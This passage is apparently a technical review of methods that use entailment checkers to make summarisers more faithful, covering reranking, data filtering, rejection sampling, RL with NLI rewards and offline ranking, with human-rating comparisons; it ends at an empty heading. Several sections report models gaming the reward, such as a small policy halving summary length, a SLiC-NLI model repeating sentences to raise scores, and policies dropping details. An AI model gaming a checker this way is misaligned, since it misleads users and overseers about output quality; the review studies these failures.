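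Agreement among metrics is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because they may all favour text that stays close to the source's wording. *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking* (2022) chose summaries largely for their word overlap and similarity of meaning with the source, without using a faithfulness checker. Scores still rose on a question-answering faithfulness metric and, for news, on FactCC. Several metrics could therefore rise together because the summaries copy more from the source. Pham and colleagues did find more copying when they used a modern checker to choose the best of eight answers.

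### What human raters found

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) measured the gains from reranking with both an NLI model and human raters. ChatGPT wrote four answers with citations to each question, and the NLI model selected the answer with the largest share of statements supported by their cited passages. On the ASQA questions, reranking raised this share by 8.6 points according to the NLI model (from 75.3% to 83.9%) and by 4.6 points according to human raters (from 74.7% to 79.3%). On ELI5, a set of questions that need explanations, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points, respectively.

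Before selection, the automatic and human figures differed by 0.6 points on ASQA and 2.0 on ELI5. Afterwards, they differed by 4.6 and 3.3. The checker's scores were close to human judgments on ordinary answers but too high on the answers selected using those scores, even with only four candidates. Human evaluation still showed that the selected answers were better supported, but in the main experiments answer correctness barely changed (40.4 to 40.2 on ASQA, 12.0 to 11.4 on ELI5).

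*SelfCite* (2025), a later system, avoids part of this problem by selecting citations without changing the answer. It samples several sets of citations for each finished statement and favours a set if the model assigns the statement a high probability given only the cited text, and a low probability when that text is removed. This selection can't make the statement vaguer or shorter, though it can improve or worsen the citations.

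Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed human evaluation for summaries in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. They found that reranking by a single metric often overfitted to it and lowered scores on the others, so they combined four metrics, weighted to match human judgments, and used the combined score to choose among ten beam-search candidates. On XSum, the score on FactCC, one of the four metrics, rose from 23.0 to 40.1. Human raters judged 49.5% of the chosen summaries free of factual errors, up from 43.5%, a gain of 12 summaries in a sample of 200. On CNN and Daily Mail, 98% of the ordinary beam-search summaries were already free of errors, which left almost no room for improvement, and raters found the chosen summaries less informative.

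Wan and colleagues also tried a method that applies the metric while the model is still writing. For each possible next word, the model drafts the rest of the summary, and the metric scores the complete draft against the source. The method then chooses the word with the highest value of

$$\log P(y_{1:t} \mid x) + w \cdot h(y_{1:t+l}, x)$$

where *x* is the article, *y* the summary, *P* the model's probability for the words up to position *t*, *h* the score of the draft after *l* more words, and *w* the metric's weight. This lookahead can reach summaries that ordinary beam search would have abandoned early. The metric here was not an entailment checker but a measure of how similar the summary's words are to the source's.

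Human raters judged lookahead better than reranking. On XSum, 56.5% of its summaries had no factual errors, and raters found its summaries the most informative of the five methods on both datasets. Raters considered lookahead a large improvement, but its FactCC score was 23.4, compared with 23.0 for plain beam search. Reranking raised the FactCC score by 17 points, though raters considered it a modest improvement.

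Some of lookahead's gain came with closer copying of the source. On XSum, its share of error-free summaries was 30% higher in relative terms than plain beam search's, while a measure of how far the wording departs from the source fell by 7%. The trade looks favourable, although the two percentages measure different things. Lookahead was also slower, taking 3 seconds per summary compared with 0.77 for reranking.

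### Recent checkers and larger pools

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk*, reranked 16 candidates with FENICE and FIZZ, two metrics that split a summary into facts and check each with an NLI model. Using FENICE to choose among Llama-3's summaries raised the FIZZ score from 25.0 to 31.1 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 22.1 to 27.4 on XSum. The improvement carried over to a second metric, but the two metrics work in much the same way.

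The measured gain from reranking depends heavily on how the candidates are generated. With three older summarisers on CNN and Daily Mail, choosing the best of 16 random samples by FENICE raised the FIZZ score from 39.4 to 55.8. A form of beam search designed to give varied candidates scored 68.4 without reranking, and reranking its candidates by FENICE added only 0.5.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) also found that beam search scored much higher than a single random sample, using AlignScore. On XSum, the summariser BART scored 61.9 with beam search and about 19 with a random sample, while a LLaMA model scored 86.1 and about 67. Reranking may therefore score far above one random sample without improving on a single text generated by a better method, such as beam search.

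Soetedjo and colleagues argue that a source checker alone is unreliable, and combine it with consensus, a preference for summaries that agree with other samples from the same model. A result from another task gives some reason to expect this to help. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used a verifier to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. Accuracy was 53.1% when 10% of the verdicts were flipped at random, and 28.7% when 30% were flipped. Taking the most common answer, with no verifier, gave 45.5%.

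Human raters saw little effect from the combined method on summaries. On a five-point scale for factuality, BART's ordinary summaries of 50 news articles averaged 4.79, which left little room for improvement. Summaries chosen by combining consensus with FENICE averaged 4.87. Those chosen by combining it with FIZZ averaged 4.77 and scored 0.2 points lower than the ordinary summaries for informativeness. Soetedjo and colleagues did not have human raters score the Llama-3 summaries or those chosen by a checker alone.

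There is little evidence on whether gains persist as the pool grows. Wan and colleagues found that the best score in the beam rose with beam size for every metric they tried. That is nearly guaranteed when the same metric selects and scores the output, and it doesn't show that people would agree with the choice. Soetedjo and colleagues tried pools of up to 64, but selected outputs by consensus alone. Faithfulness scores generally kept rising on CNN and Daily Mail, but on XSum they rose up to 32 candidates and then fell. Because the candidates also defined the consensus, a larger pool changed how they were scored as well as how many there were to choose from. None of these experiments used human ratings to test a modern source checker on increasingly large pools, so the human-rated gains from pools of four and ten can't be assumed to grow, or even to last, with a hundred.

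## Filtering training data by entailment score

Unlike reranking, filtering changes the generator. It appeals to developers because many reference summaries in standard training sets contain claims that their sources don't support, and models trained on them learn to make unsupported claims too.

### Unsupported reference summaries

XSum treats the opening line of each BBC article as a summary of the rest, but journalists often put facts in that line that they never repeat. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cycling report whose reference summary places the race in Paris, which the remaining text never mentions. The paper cites an earlier finding that over 70% of XSum's reference summaries contain factual inconsistencies.

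Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, classified 300 headlines from the Gigaword news collection and found that 35% required facts missing from the accompanying text. One headline dates a Microsoft release to Thursday, although the text gives no day. A model that learns to predict such headlines will also invent days for other stories.

In standard training, the model must give these examples some probability, because the loss is the negative log-probability of each reference and a single reference with a probability of zero would make it infinite. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, saw the effect in plain-language summaries of Cochrane medical reviews. Some references say the evidence is current to a certain date, though the source has no such date, and the trained models wrote the same sentence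 with incorrect dates.

### Ways to act on a checker's verdicts

The simplest filter deletes every example that scores below a threshold. In the cycling example, this removes Paris but also the supported fact that the rider had won her second title in two nights. This kind of filter can discard most of a training set. Flores and Cohan used a simple rule in place of a checker, flagging names, dates and numbers absent from the source. Deleting every example with a flagged item cut the Cochrane training set from 3,568 examples to 245, while deleting only the sentences with flagged items left 3,479. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, deleting sentences reduced the share of outputs with a flagged item from 68.1% to 32.0%, but deleting whole examples reduced it only to 66.7%. The filter and the evaluation used the same rule, so these figures may overstate the gain in faithfulness.

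*Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) keeps every example and adds a marker to the input showing how much of the reference is unsupported. The model learns what each marker means, so a user can request the least unsupported content by adding the corresponding marker to the input.

**Masking.** Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, keep the example but ignore the unsupported words when computing the loss:

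$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} M_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the source, *y_t* is the summary's word at position *t*, and *M_t* is 0 for a word that the checker flags and 1 otherwise. The checker, a retrained version of the link-by-link method from the reranking tests, caught 84% of the unsupported words in a test set, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported. Masking the flagged words still raised the average share of "factual" ratings from 37.4% to 46.5% when seven people rated summaries of 50 XSum articles.

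Masking stops the model from being trained to write "Paris" but doesn't discourage it from doing so. Unlikelihood training discourages flagged words by adding a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives them.

To build preference pairs, a developer has a model write several outputs for one source, then uses the output the checker scores highest as the preferred answer and the one it scores lowest as the rejected answer. This keeps difficult sources in the training set, because a pair needs only a difference in score. But it also favors overrated outputs as preferred answers and underrated ones as rejected answers, so the true gap in quality is usually smaller than the gap in scores. The model can also learn other differences between the two texts, such as length or the amount of copying, unless the developer matches the texts on them.

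Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation needs no checker. It first trains on all the data, then ignores the examples with the highest loss, which were 60% of the data in their Gigaword experiment. The method assumes that unsupported facts are hard to predict. Headlines that needed new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Human raters gave the resulting headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for ordinary beam search and 3.63 for the human-written headlines. That system also restricted its output to the most probable tenth of its samples, so the improvement isn't due to truncation alone. Kang and Hashimoto say that the method favours easily predicted titles, which may well be the ones that stay closest to the source.

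Later tests of loss truncation were less favourable. Goyal and Durrett's raters gave it 39.1%, only 1.7 points more than ordinary training. Flores and Cohan found that the losses of supported and unsupported examples overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them cleanly.

### The XLSum study

*Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest human evaluation of filtering. It used XLSum, a collection of about a million BBC articles and summaries in 45 languages. A multilingual NLI model scored each training summary against its article, and the filter kept those scoring above 0.5. It kept an average of 41%, ranging from 28% for Punjabi to 69% for Japanese, and less than half in 38 of the languages.

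Some of these rejections were probably mistakes, since the checker had NLI training data in only 15 languages. But human raters were even stricter and judged only 31% of a sample of reference summaries to be fully supported.

Aharoni and colleagues trained one model on all the data, one on the filtered data, and one on all the data with each example labeled with its verdict. They saved versions of each model during training and picked the one with the best NLI score and the one with the best ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference. Three raters then judged 100 summaries per language from each of these versions.

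| Training data | Version chosen by | NLI score | Fully supported (raters) | Good summary (raters) | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ROUGE | 64.3 | 44% | 37% | 0.93 |
| All | NLI | 67.8 | 47% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 72.2 | 46% | 39% | 0.89 |
| Filtered | NLI | 76.5 | 52% | 45% | 0.87 |
| Labelled | ROUGE | 72.2 | 49% | 41% | 1.00 |
| Labelled | NLI | 71.4 | 47% | 40% | 0.81 |

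The filtered model chosen by NLI score did best on both human measures, with a statistically significant lead over every other system. But its eight-point gain in supported summaries over the ordinary model overstates the effect of filtering, because choosing by NLI score alone raised the ordinary model by three points. When both versions were chosen by ROUGE, filtering raised the NLI score by eight points but the human rating by only two. Labelling did better in that comparison, gaining five points without shortening the summaries.

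As a control, Aharoni and colleagues also trained a model on a random subset with as many examples per language as the filter had kept. It had an NLI score of 69.6, so about two-thirds of the filtered model's gain (with both versions chosen by ROUGE) appeared without the checker. One possible reason is that longer training on noisy references teaches a model to add unsupported facts. Consistent with this, all three main models reached their best NLI scores earlier in training than their best ROUGE scores. Raters did not judge the random-subset model, so its real faithfulness is unknown.

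### Other checkers and thresholds

How much data remains depends heavily on the checker and the threshold. Roit and colleagues' NLI filter kept 60% of XSum. Guo and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter on each of three metrics, only one of them based on entailment, and kept 58%. Chaudhury and colleagues required a score of at least 0.9 from their ANLI checker, which left 6,925 of about 204,000 examples, or 3%.

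Such a strict filter can lower the score it selects for. Chaudhury and colleagues' main ANLI-filtered model was trained on 6,476 examples and scored 69.3 on ANLI, while the same summariser trained on all of XSum scored 75.9. Filtering with SummaC worked better, raising the score on FactGraph, an independent metric, from 19.3 to 30.6. That gain was much larger than the one from reranking with SummaC, but ROUGE fell from 38.0 to 31.2. Without human ratings or a comparison with a random subset of the same size, it is hard to tell how much of either change came from better data.

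For an article on South Sudan, the model trained on SummaC-filtered data correctly reported a United Nations warning that the war could lead to genocide and ethnic cleansing. The model trained on ANLI-filtered data wrote only that the war "is spiralling out of control", which the article supports but which leaves out most of the news.

Guo and colleagues did include a random subset. On XSum, training on it beat training on the full set on two of three factuality metrics, much as in the XLSum study. Training on their filtered set beat both on all three, but they had filtered with those same metrics and did no human evaluation.

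*Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation* (Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) compared dropping, masking and penalising. Its models read a Wikipedia article in French, German, Czech or Chinese and write an English summary. Annotators found 37% to 48% of sampled reference sentences unsupported, depending on the language, but the filter removed only the lowest-scoring 10% of examples, or 20% for Chinese. Two bilingual annotators per language rated summaries of 20 French and 20 Chinese articles on a scale of 1 to 4.

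| Method | French: faithfulness | French: informativeness | Chinese: faithfulness | Chinese: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.13 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| Dropping | 2.28 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.96 |
| Masking | 2.98 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 2.18 |
| Penalising | 3.10 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.30 |

In human ratings, dropping examples barely improved faithfulness, while masking and penalising, which target individual sentences, improved it a lot. The automatic checker's scores barely showed this difference. On French articles, they were 38.1 for ordinary training, 46.7 for dropping, and 47.5 for both masking and penalising. The human sample is small and the annotators often disagreed about faithfulness, but the methods ranked in the same order in both languages.

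### What else a filter selects

A filter could favour short summaries because they contain fewer claims that might fail. If a filter requires every claim to be supported, and each claim has an independent 90% chance of being supported, a one-claim summary passes 90% of the time and a five-claim summary 59% of the time. Averaging scores across claims, as many metrics do, weakens this effect.

The measured changes in summary length are small. Guo and colleagues' filter left the average XSum summary at 23 words and raised the CNN and Daily Mail average from 54 to 56. It favoured shorter source documents, reducing the average source length on CNN and Daily Mail from 788 words to 726. In the XLSum study, filtering shortened the outputs from 0.93 to 0.89 of the reference length, or from 0.88 to 0.87 when versions were chosen by NLI score. Chaudhury and colleagues report neither length nor copying.

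The evidence that filtering makes outputs more literal is clearer. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini trained English-to-English models after removing increasing shares of the data, then measured the copying in the models' summaries. Both faithfulness scores below are automatic. INFUSE is the NLI checker used to filter the data, and UniEval is a separate metric.

| Data removed | INFUSE | UniEval | Density of copying | Four-word sequences not in source |
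|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.7 | 78.1 | 5.4 | 73% |
| 20% | 51.2 | 79.7 | 6.5 | 70% |
| 30% | 51.0 | 77.9 | 4.8 | 75% |
| 40% | 55.4 | 81.0 | 8.3 | 65% |
| 50% | 55.2 | 80.6 | 7.4 | 66% |

The summaries did not get shorter. Density doesn't rise steadily, but UniEval ranks the five models in the same order as density, and INFUSE differs only in swapping the bottom two. With five models this could be partly chance, but it suggests that much of the apparent gain in faithfulness came from copying longer passages.

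Word overlap alone doesn't explain what an NLI filter achieves. Aharoni and colleagues also trained a model on the summaries that overlapped most with their articles. Its NLI score was 67.4, below the 69.6 of the model trained on a random subset. Selecting literal examples may also change summary length in some datasets but not others. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that more literal summaries were shorter in WikiHow, a set of instructional articles, but that length hardly varied with literalness in Gigaword.

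Filtering also concentrates the checker's mistakes. Suppose half of the references are supported, and the checker passes 90% of these and 30% of the rest. Filtering raises the supported share from 50% to 75%, but unsupported references that the checker passes also grow from 15% of the data to 25%. A model trained on the filtered set sees a higher proportion of the errors that the checker misses, and the same checker will then miss them in the model's outputs.

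When Flores and Cohan tried GPT-4 as a checker, it did not flag the unsupported Cochrane dates. A GPT-4 filter would therefore have kept the sentences that taught the models to invent dates.

### From one pass to repeated rounds

When developers filter a fixed dataset, the checker can make mistakes only on text that the original writers produced. In rejection sampling, a model generates outputs, the checker discards those that score below a threshold, and the same or another model trains on the rest. *MedAgent-R1* uses this method and also requires a correct answer, which excludes many supported but useless responses.

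One round of filtering can change a model only by a limited amount. If a share *a* of its outputs pass the filter and it learns to reproduce the distribution of passing outputs exactly, its KL divergence from the starting model is −log *a*. For a pass rate of 41%, that is 0.9 nats, less than the 1.2 nats for best-of-eight sampling. Repeating the same filter would then change nothing, because every new output would already pass.

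Repetition matters when selection continues to favour higher scores. Suppose the filter keeps each output with a probability equal to its checker score *g*, and the model again learns the result exactly. After *k* rounds, its distribution over outputs for a given source is

$$q_k(y) \propto q_0(y)\, g(y)^k$$

where *q₀* is the starting model. An output scoring 0.9 gains a factor of 1.5 over one scoring 0.6 in the first round, and a factor of 58 after ten. This is the same distribution that reinforcement learning would aim for with log *g* as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/*k*, so each extra round acts like a weaker penalty. Choosing the best of four outputs in each of three rounds compounds in a similar way, and is equivalent to choosing the best of 64 from the original model.

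Sclar, West and colleagues (2022), in *Referee*, ran three rounds of filtering and training. GPT-3 wrote the first summaries of single news sentences, an NLI model removed those that the source did not entail, and a smaller model trained on the rest. That model then wrote the summaries for the next round. By the end, the NLI model classified 89% of the summaries as entailed, compared with 76% for GPT-3's shortest summaries and 79% for a version trained without the NLI filter.

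Human raters saw almost no difference in faithfulness, scoring the final model 0.835 and GPT-3 0.825 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared only summaries of similar length, while the checker's figures cover summaries of all lengths, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. The final summaries were much shorter, but a separate filter required shorter text in every round, so the entailment filter may not be the cause. Sclar and colleagues warn that the NLI model's errors may carry over from one round to the next. Reinforcement learning gives these errors many more chances to accumulate.

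## Reinforcement learning with an entailment reward

The earliest entailment rewards for summarization did not compare the summary with the article at all. They compared it with a human-written reference summary.

### From the reference summary to the source

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a summariser on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their reward was the average entailment probability across the generated sentences, with the reference summary as the premise and each sentence as a hypothesis. They reasoned that if the article entails the reference and the reference entails a sentence, the article entails that sentence too. Using the full article as the premise worked less well, probably because their classifier had been trained on much shorter premises.

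Unlike a source-based reward, a reference-based reward gives little credit for a sentence about a side issue, even if the article supports it, because the reference contains only the main points. But it also rewards the model for repeating the reference's mistakes. If the reference places a cycling race in Paris and the article doesn't, the model earns credit for writing "Paris".

Pasunuru and Bansal had already noticed that very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores, so they multiplied the reward by a length factor:

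$$\text{reward} = \text{entailment score} \times \frac{\text{words in the generated summary}}{\text{words in the reference summary}}$$

A summary half as long as the reference loses half its reward. As written, the factor has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference gets double the reward.

The gain in entailment was small. The average score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, and a model rewarded only for word overlap with the reference achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 28.2%. Part of the reason may be the classifier, which used decomposable attention, a design that did no better than chance when Falke and colleagues later reranked summaries with it. The model did not copy more from the article, since the share of four-word sequences absent from the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%. Human raters preferred the final system to an earlier one, but the final system was also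 rewarded for including important words, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of entailment.

By 2023 there were two good reasons to stop using reference summaries in the reward. NLI models could judge a summary against a whole article, and the references in some datasets had turned out to be very unreliable. When Roit and colleagues asked raters to check XSum's reference summaries, the raters judged them fully supported in only 23.6% of ratings. A reward that compares the summary only with the source article avoids these errors and allows training on articles that nobody has summarised.

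### The reward and the training loop

Roit and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained to summarise XSum articles with supervised learning. They kept a frozen copy, called the anchor, and trained another copy as the policy. The checker was a T5 model of the same size, trained on the adversarial NLI examples described earlier. Given the article and the complete summary, it output "1" for entailed or "0" for not entailed.

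The reward was the logarithm of the probability the checker assigned to "1". The policy received it at the last token of the summary and got zero at every earlier token. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 received a reward of −0.11, one with 0.5 received −0.69, and one with 0.01 received −4.6. The logarithm penalizes clearly unsupported summaries heavily but adds little reward for raising the probability from 0.9 to 1.

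A second term charged the policy for moving away from the anchor. The full reward at token *t* was

$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,r_t^{\text{NLI}} + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SL}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

where *x* is the article, *y_t* the token, π_SL the supervised anchor and π_RL the policy. The second term is negative whenever the policy gives its chosen token a higher probability than the anchor does. Added up over a summary and averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithms equal minus the KL divergence. The weight α sets the balance between the two aims.

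Repeating the probabilistic filtering from the previous section would produce the optimal policy under this reward. This would take nine rounds when α is 0.1 and four when α is 0.2, though actual reinforcement learning may stop well short of that optimum.

Training repeated the usual cycle of writing summaries, scoring them and updating the policy. Each update made tokens more likely if they led to a higher reward than expected, and less likely if they led to a lower one. The expected reward came from a value network, a second model that predicts the reward still to come. Its predictions matter because a single score at the end of a summary doesn't show which words lowered it. The first 5,000 of the 20,000 training steps updated only the value network, so that its poor early predictions could not damage the policy.

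Roit and colleagues reported two versions of the 11-billion-parameter model. The lightly regularized one used α = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1, and the strongly regularized one used α = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3. Because both settings differ, α alone doesn't explain their differences in behavior. In a wider set of runs, a lower α and a higher temperature were each associated with more entailment and less word overlap with the reference.

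### Results on XSum

The comparison included a model trained only on reference summaries that the same checker accepted. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per model. They answered yes or no to whether the article fully supported the summary, whether the summary captured the main idea, and whether it was concise.

| Model | Entailed (checker) | Supported (raters) | Main idea (raters) | Concise (raters) | Words | Coverage |
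|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| RL, strongly regularized | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| RL, lightly regularized | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

The improvement in faithfulness was real. The share of "supported" ratings rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. The published margins of error, about five points, are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if three ratings of the same summary were independent, but a 29-point gain would be very unlikely to occur by chance even with only one rating per summary. A separate question-answering metric also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8.

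Using the checker as a reward for reinforcement learning also raised scores far more than using it as a filter. Filtering raised the checker's score by almost 11 points and the raters' score by 4, though the latter gain is within the margin of error. The lightly regularized policy gained about 30 points on both.

The checker nevertheless greatly overstated how faithful the summaries were. It implied that about one in twenty of the lightly regularized policy's summaries was unsupported, while more than two in five ratings marked them as unsupported. This gap was 38 points, almost the same as the supervised model's 37. Training mostly removed the errors that the checker could detect, so the checker found a smaller share of those that remained. Even if every summary it rejected was truly unsupported, it would have caught only about half of the supervised model's unsupported summaries and an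 eighth of the policy's. These figures are rough because the checker scored the whole test set and the raters saw only a sample.

The higher ratings for main ideas and conciseness are good evidence that the model did not resort to empty statements. They are weaker evidence about whether it lost detail. The trained summaries were 18% shorter than the supervised ones, and the raters' instructions defined a concise summary as one limited to necessary details, which a shorter summary can satisfy more easily. Raters were not asked whether anything useful was missing.

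Copying played little part in this experiment. Coverage rose by six points, but density rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, so the summaries used more of the article's words without copying long phrases. Roit and colleagues suggest that coverage rose because the policy dropped details from outside the article, which tend to be expressed in words it doesn't contain.

The method had less to correct on the other two datasets. On Reddit posts, the supervised summariser already scored 94.1% with the checker, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4%. When the Reddit models summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, the score rose from 92.5% to 95.0% and density fell slightly, from 5.5 to 5.3. Roit and colleagues used only automatic metrics for these two datasets, so the human ratings showing a gain come only from XSum.

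### What the policy changed, and what it missed

To see how the summaries improved, Roit and colleagues followed 200 articles through the strongly regularized run and compared the summaries every 4,000 steps. They studied 60 cases in which the checker's verdict flipped from one checkpoint to the next, usually from rejected to accepted. Some cases involved more than one kind of change:

- **Omissions (27 cases).** A summary first reported that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park. The later version left out the reason for the arrests.
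- **Broader wording (13 cases).** Two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" became two astronauts who had "returned to Earth".
- **Changed claims (16 cases).** An official who had said that Boko Haram was no longer a threat now denied that the group was behind a mosque attack.
- **Replaced details (8 cases).** The summary kept its main claim but swapped one participant or other detail for another.

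In up to two-thirds of the cases, the summary became acceptable by claiming less. Claiming less is usually an improvement when the original claim was unsupported. But the sample can't show how often the policy weakened claims that were already supported, because the checker would have accepted both versions and the verdict would not have flipped.

A flipped verdict doesn't guarantee a correct summary either. In the water park example, the checker accepted the later version, but the boy's age had changed from three to four, so at least one version gave the wrong age.

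Roit and colleagues also examined the errors left in the lightly regularized policy's summaries. By majority vote, raters had found 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of these, the error was local, mostly an added name, number, place or role. For example, one summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, though the article named him without giving his job. Another five contradicted the article, and five more contained major inventions.

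The checker had accepted most of the summaries with local errors. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on world knowledge from its training instead of on the article alone. If so, it was partly judging whether claims were true, not just whether the article supported them. Further training against the same checker would not train the policy to remove these errors.

### The failure of the small model

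The same method failed badly at a smaller scale. Roit and colleagues trained T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters using identical settings. The two larger models changed their average summary length only slightly, but the smallest began writing summaries about half as long as the references. Its entailment rate still rose well above the supervised model's, as it did at the other two sizes, so the failure was not visible in the reward.

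They offer two possible explanations. A larger policy may be better at raising entailment while still writing a proper summary. Alternatively, a larger anchor may give a lower probability to uninformative or heavily copied summaries, which would increase the KL penalty for writing them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the anchor was always the same size as the policy. Training a small policy against a large anchor would help separate them.

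A policy with 220 million parameters can avoid this failure. In Roit and colleagues' main results, a policy of that size averaged 17.7 words per summary and raised the checker's score from 52.4% to 79.9%. Human raters also judged 38.3% of a small policy's summaries supported, close to the share for the strongly regularized large policy. Small models may need more careful settings.

A later paper, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, reports that early attempts to use metric scores directly as rewards often made models lose their existing abilities unless both the policy and the metric were large, but it gives no figures for those attempts. Using a larger model does not reliably prevent problems, though. Without a KL penalty, a 9-billion-parameter model in Pham and colleagues' experiments cut its answers from 74 words to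 14.

### Ranking candidates offline

A developer can also train on a checker's scores without running the checker throughout training. Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, had a supervised summariser write several candidates for each training article and scored them once with an NLI model. They then trained the summariser on pairs of candidates with the loss

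$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ \beta - \log P(y_+ \mid x) + \log P(y_- \mid x)\right)$$

where *y*₊ is the candidate with the higher entailment score and *y*₋ the one with the lower score. The loss reaches zero once the log-probability of *y*₊ exceeds that of *y*₋ by the margin β. A separate KL term kept the model close to its starting point. This method is called SLiC-NLI.

Because the candidates come from the starting model, the checker never scores the new kinds of text that training produces. That didn't prevent gaming. Zablotskaia and colleagues noticed that the model could "cheat" by writing longer summaries, often by repeating the same sentence. A repeated sentence is still supported, and the NLI score rose slightly with length. They countered this by weighting each candidate's log-probability by

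$$f_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left|1 - \frac{\text{length of the candidate}}{\text{length of the reference}}\right|$$

This gives a candidate a weight of 1 if it is as long as the reference, 0.5 if it is half as long, and 0 if it is twice as long. The table shows three of the five datasets. Each cell lists the figures for the supervised model, SLiC-NLI, and SLiC-NLI with length control, in that order.

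| Dataset | Entailed (checker) | Words | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 48.5% → 80.0% → 74.2% | 17.8 → 18.6 → 15.7 | 0.4% → 0.6% → 0.3% |
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 73.0% → 86.6% → 84.6% | 18.6 → 30.0 → 20.6 | 2.0% → 5.3% → 1.7% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 92.6% → 94.6% → 94.2% | 51.1 → 66.5 → 63.6 | 2.7% → 15.7% → 6.1% |

On the chat dialogues, length control removed most of the extra words and all of the extra repetition, and lowered entailment by only two points. On XSum, the model hardly repeated itself, so length control had less to fix. Human raters judged 67% of the supervised model's XSum summaries factual, compared with 85% for SLiC-NLI and 82% with length control. Overall quality was 2.96, 3.43 and 3.21, respectively, on a five-point scale.

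The shortcut here made outputs longer through repetition, whereas the one in Roit and colleagues' small model made them shorter. Penalizing only short outputs, as Pasunuru and Bansal's factor did, would have encouraged the repetition. Developers therefore can't assume that an entailment objective will make text shorter.

The human ratings also make the size of the overstatement that Roit and colleagues found less certain. Both studies used XsUM and an 11-billion-parameter T5 checker trained on the same adversarial examples, but Zablotskaia and colleagues' raters were more generous than the checker. They judged 60% of the reference summaries factual, while Roit and colleagues' raters gave the references 23.6%. One study took a majority vote of crowd workers, while the other averaged the answers of trained raters who were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation.

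The stricter figure seems closer to the truth, since earlier work also found unsupported claims in most XSum references. How much a checker appears to overstate faithfulness still depends heavily on the human standard used for comparison, but both studies found large gains when they applied the same standard before and after training.

*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a similar ranking loss with only 1,000 training articles per dataset, ranking candidates by either DAE or BARTScore. DAE, the link-by-link entailment method, scored each summary by its least factual grammatical link. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article, rather than checking entailment. The comparison model was trained the same way to optimize ROUGE.

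| Dataset | Ranked by | Factual (human) | Relevance (human, 1–5) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | ROUGE | 76% | 4.17 | 45.8 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | BARTScore | 99% | 3.96 | 41.1 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | DAE | 99% | 4.04 | 42.2 |
| XSum | ROUGE | 38% | 3.25 | 47.3 |
| XSum | BARTScore | 51% | 3.50 | 41.9 |
| XSum | DAE | 50% | 3.29 | 44.4 |

The gains on CNN and Daily Mail are large, and ranking by either metric also raised the other substantially. But Chern and colleagues did not report how long the summaries were or how much they copied from the articles. A model can reach 99% on these articles by copying sentences from them, so it isn't clear how much better the model became at writing supported sentences of its own. The baseline was trained on ROUGE, which may have reduced its faithfulness, so the differences don't measure improvement over the starting model.

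A newer version of the offline approach trains only on preference pairs where two metrics agree. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, this raised BART's AlignScore on XSum from 61.9 to 86.6. But when ChatGPT compared overall quality across four models and two datasets, it preferred the summaries of the ordinary supervised or instruction-tuned models in seven of eight cases. Its explanations suggested that the preference-trained models had dropped details to reduce the risk of error.

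Offline ranking takes less compute than reinforcement learning and may suit small models better. SLiC-NLI worked on XSum with a 500-million-parameter model, and Chern and colleagues improved models of similar size. None of these papers trained the same model with both methods and had people rate the results, so the evidence doesn't show which method produces more faithful text.

### Recipes since 2025

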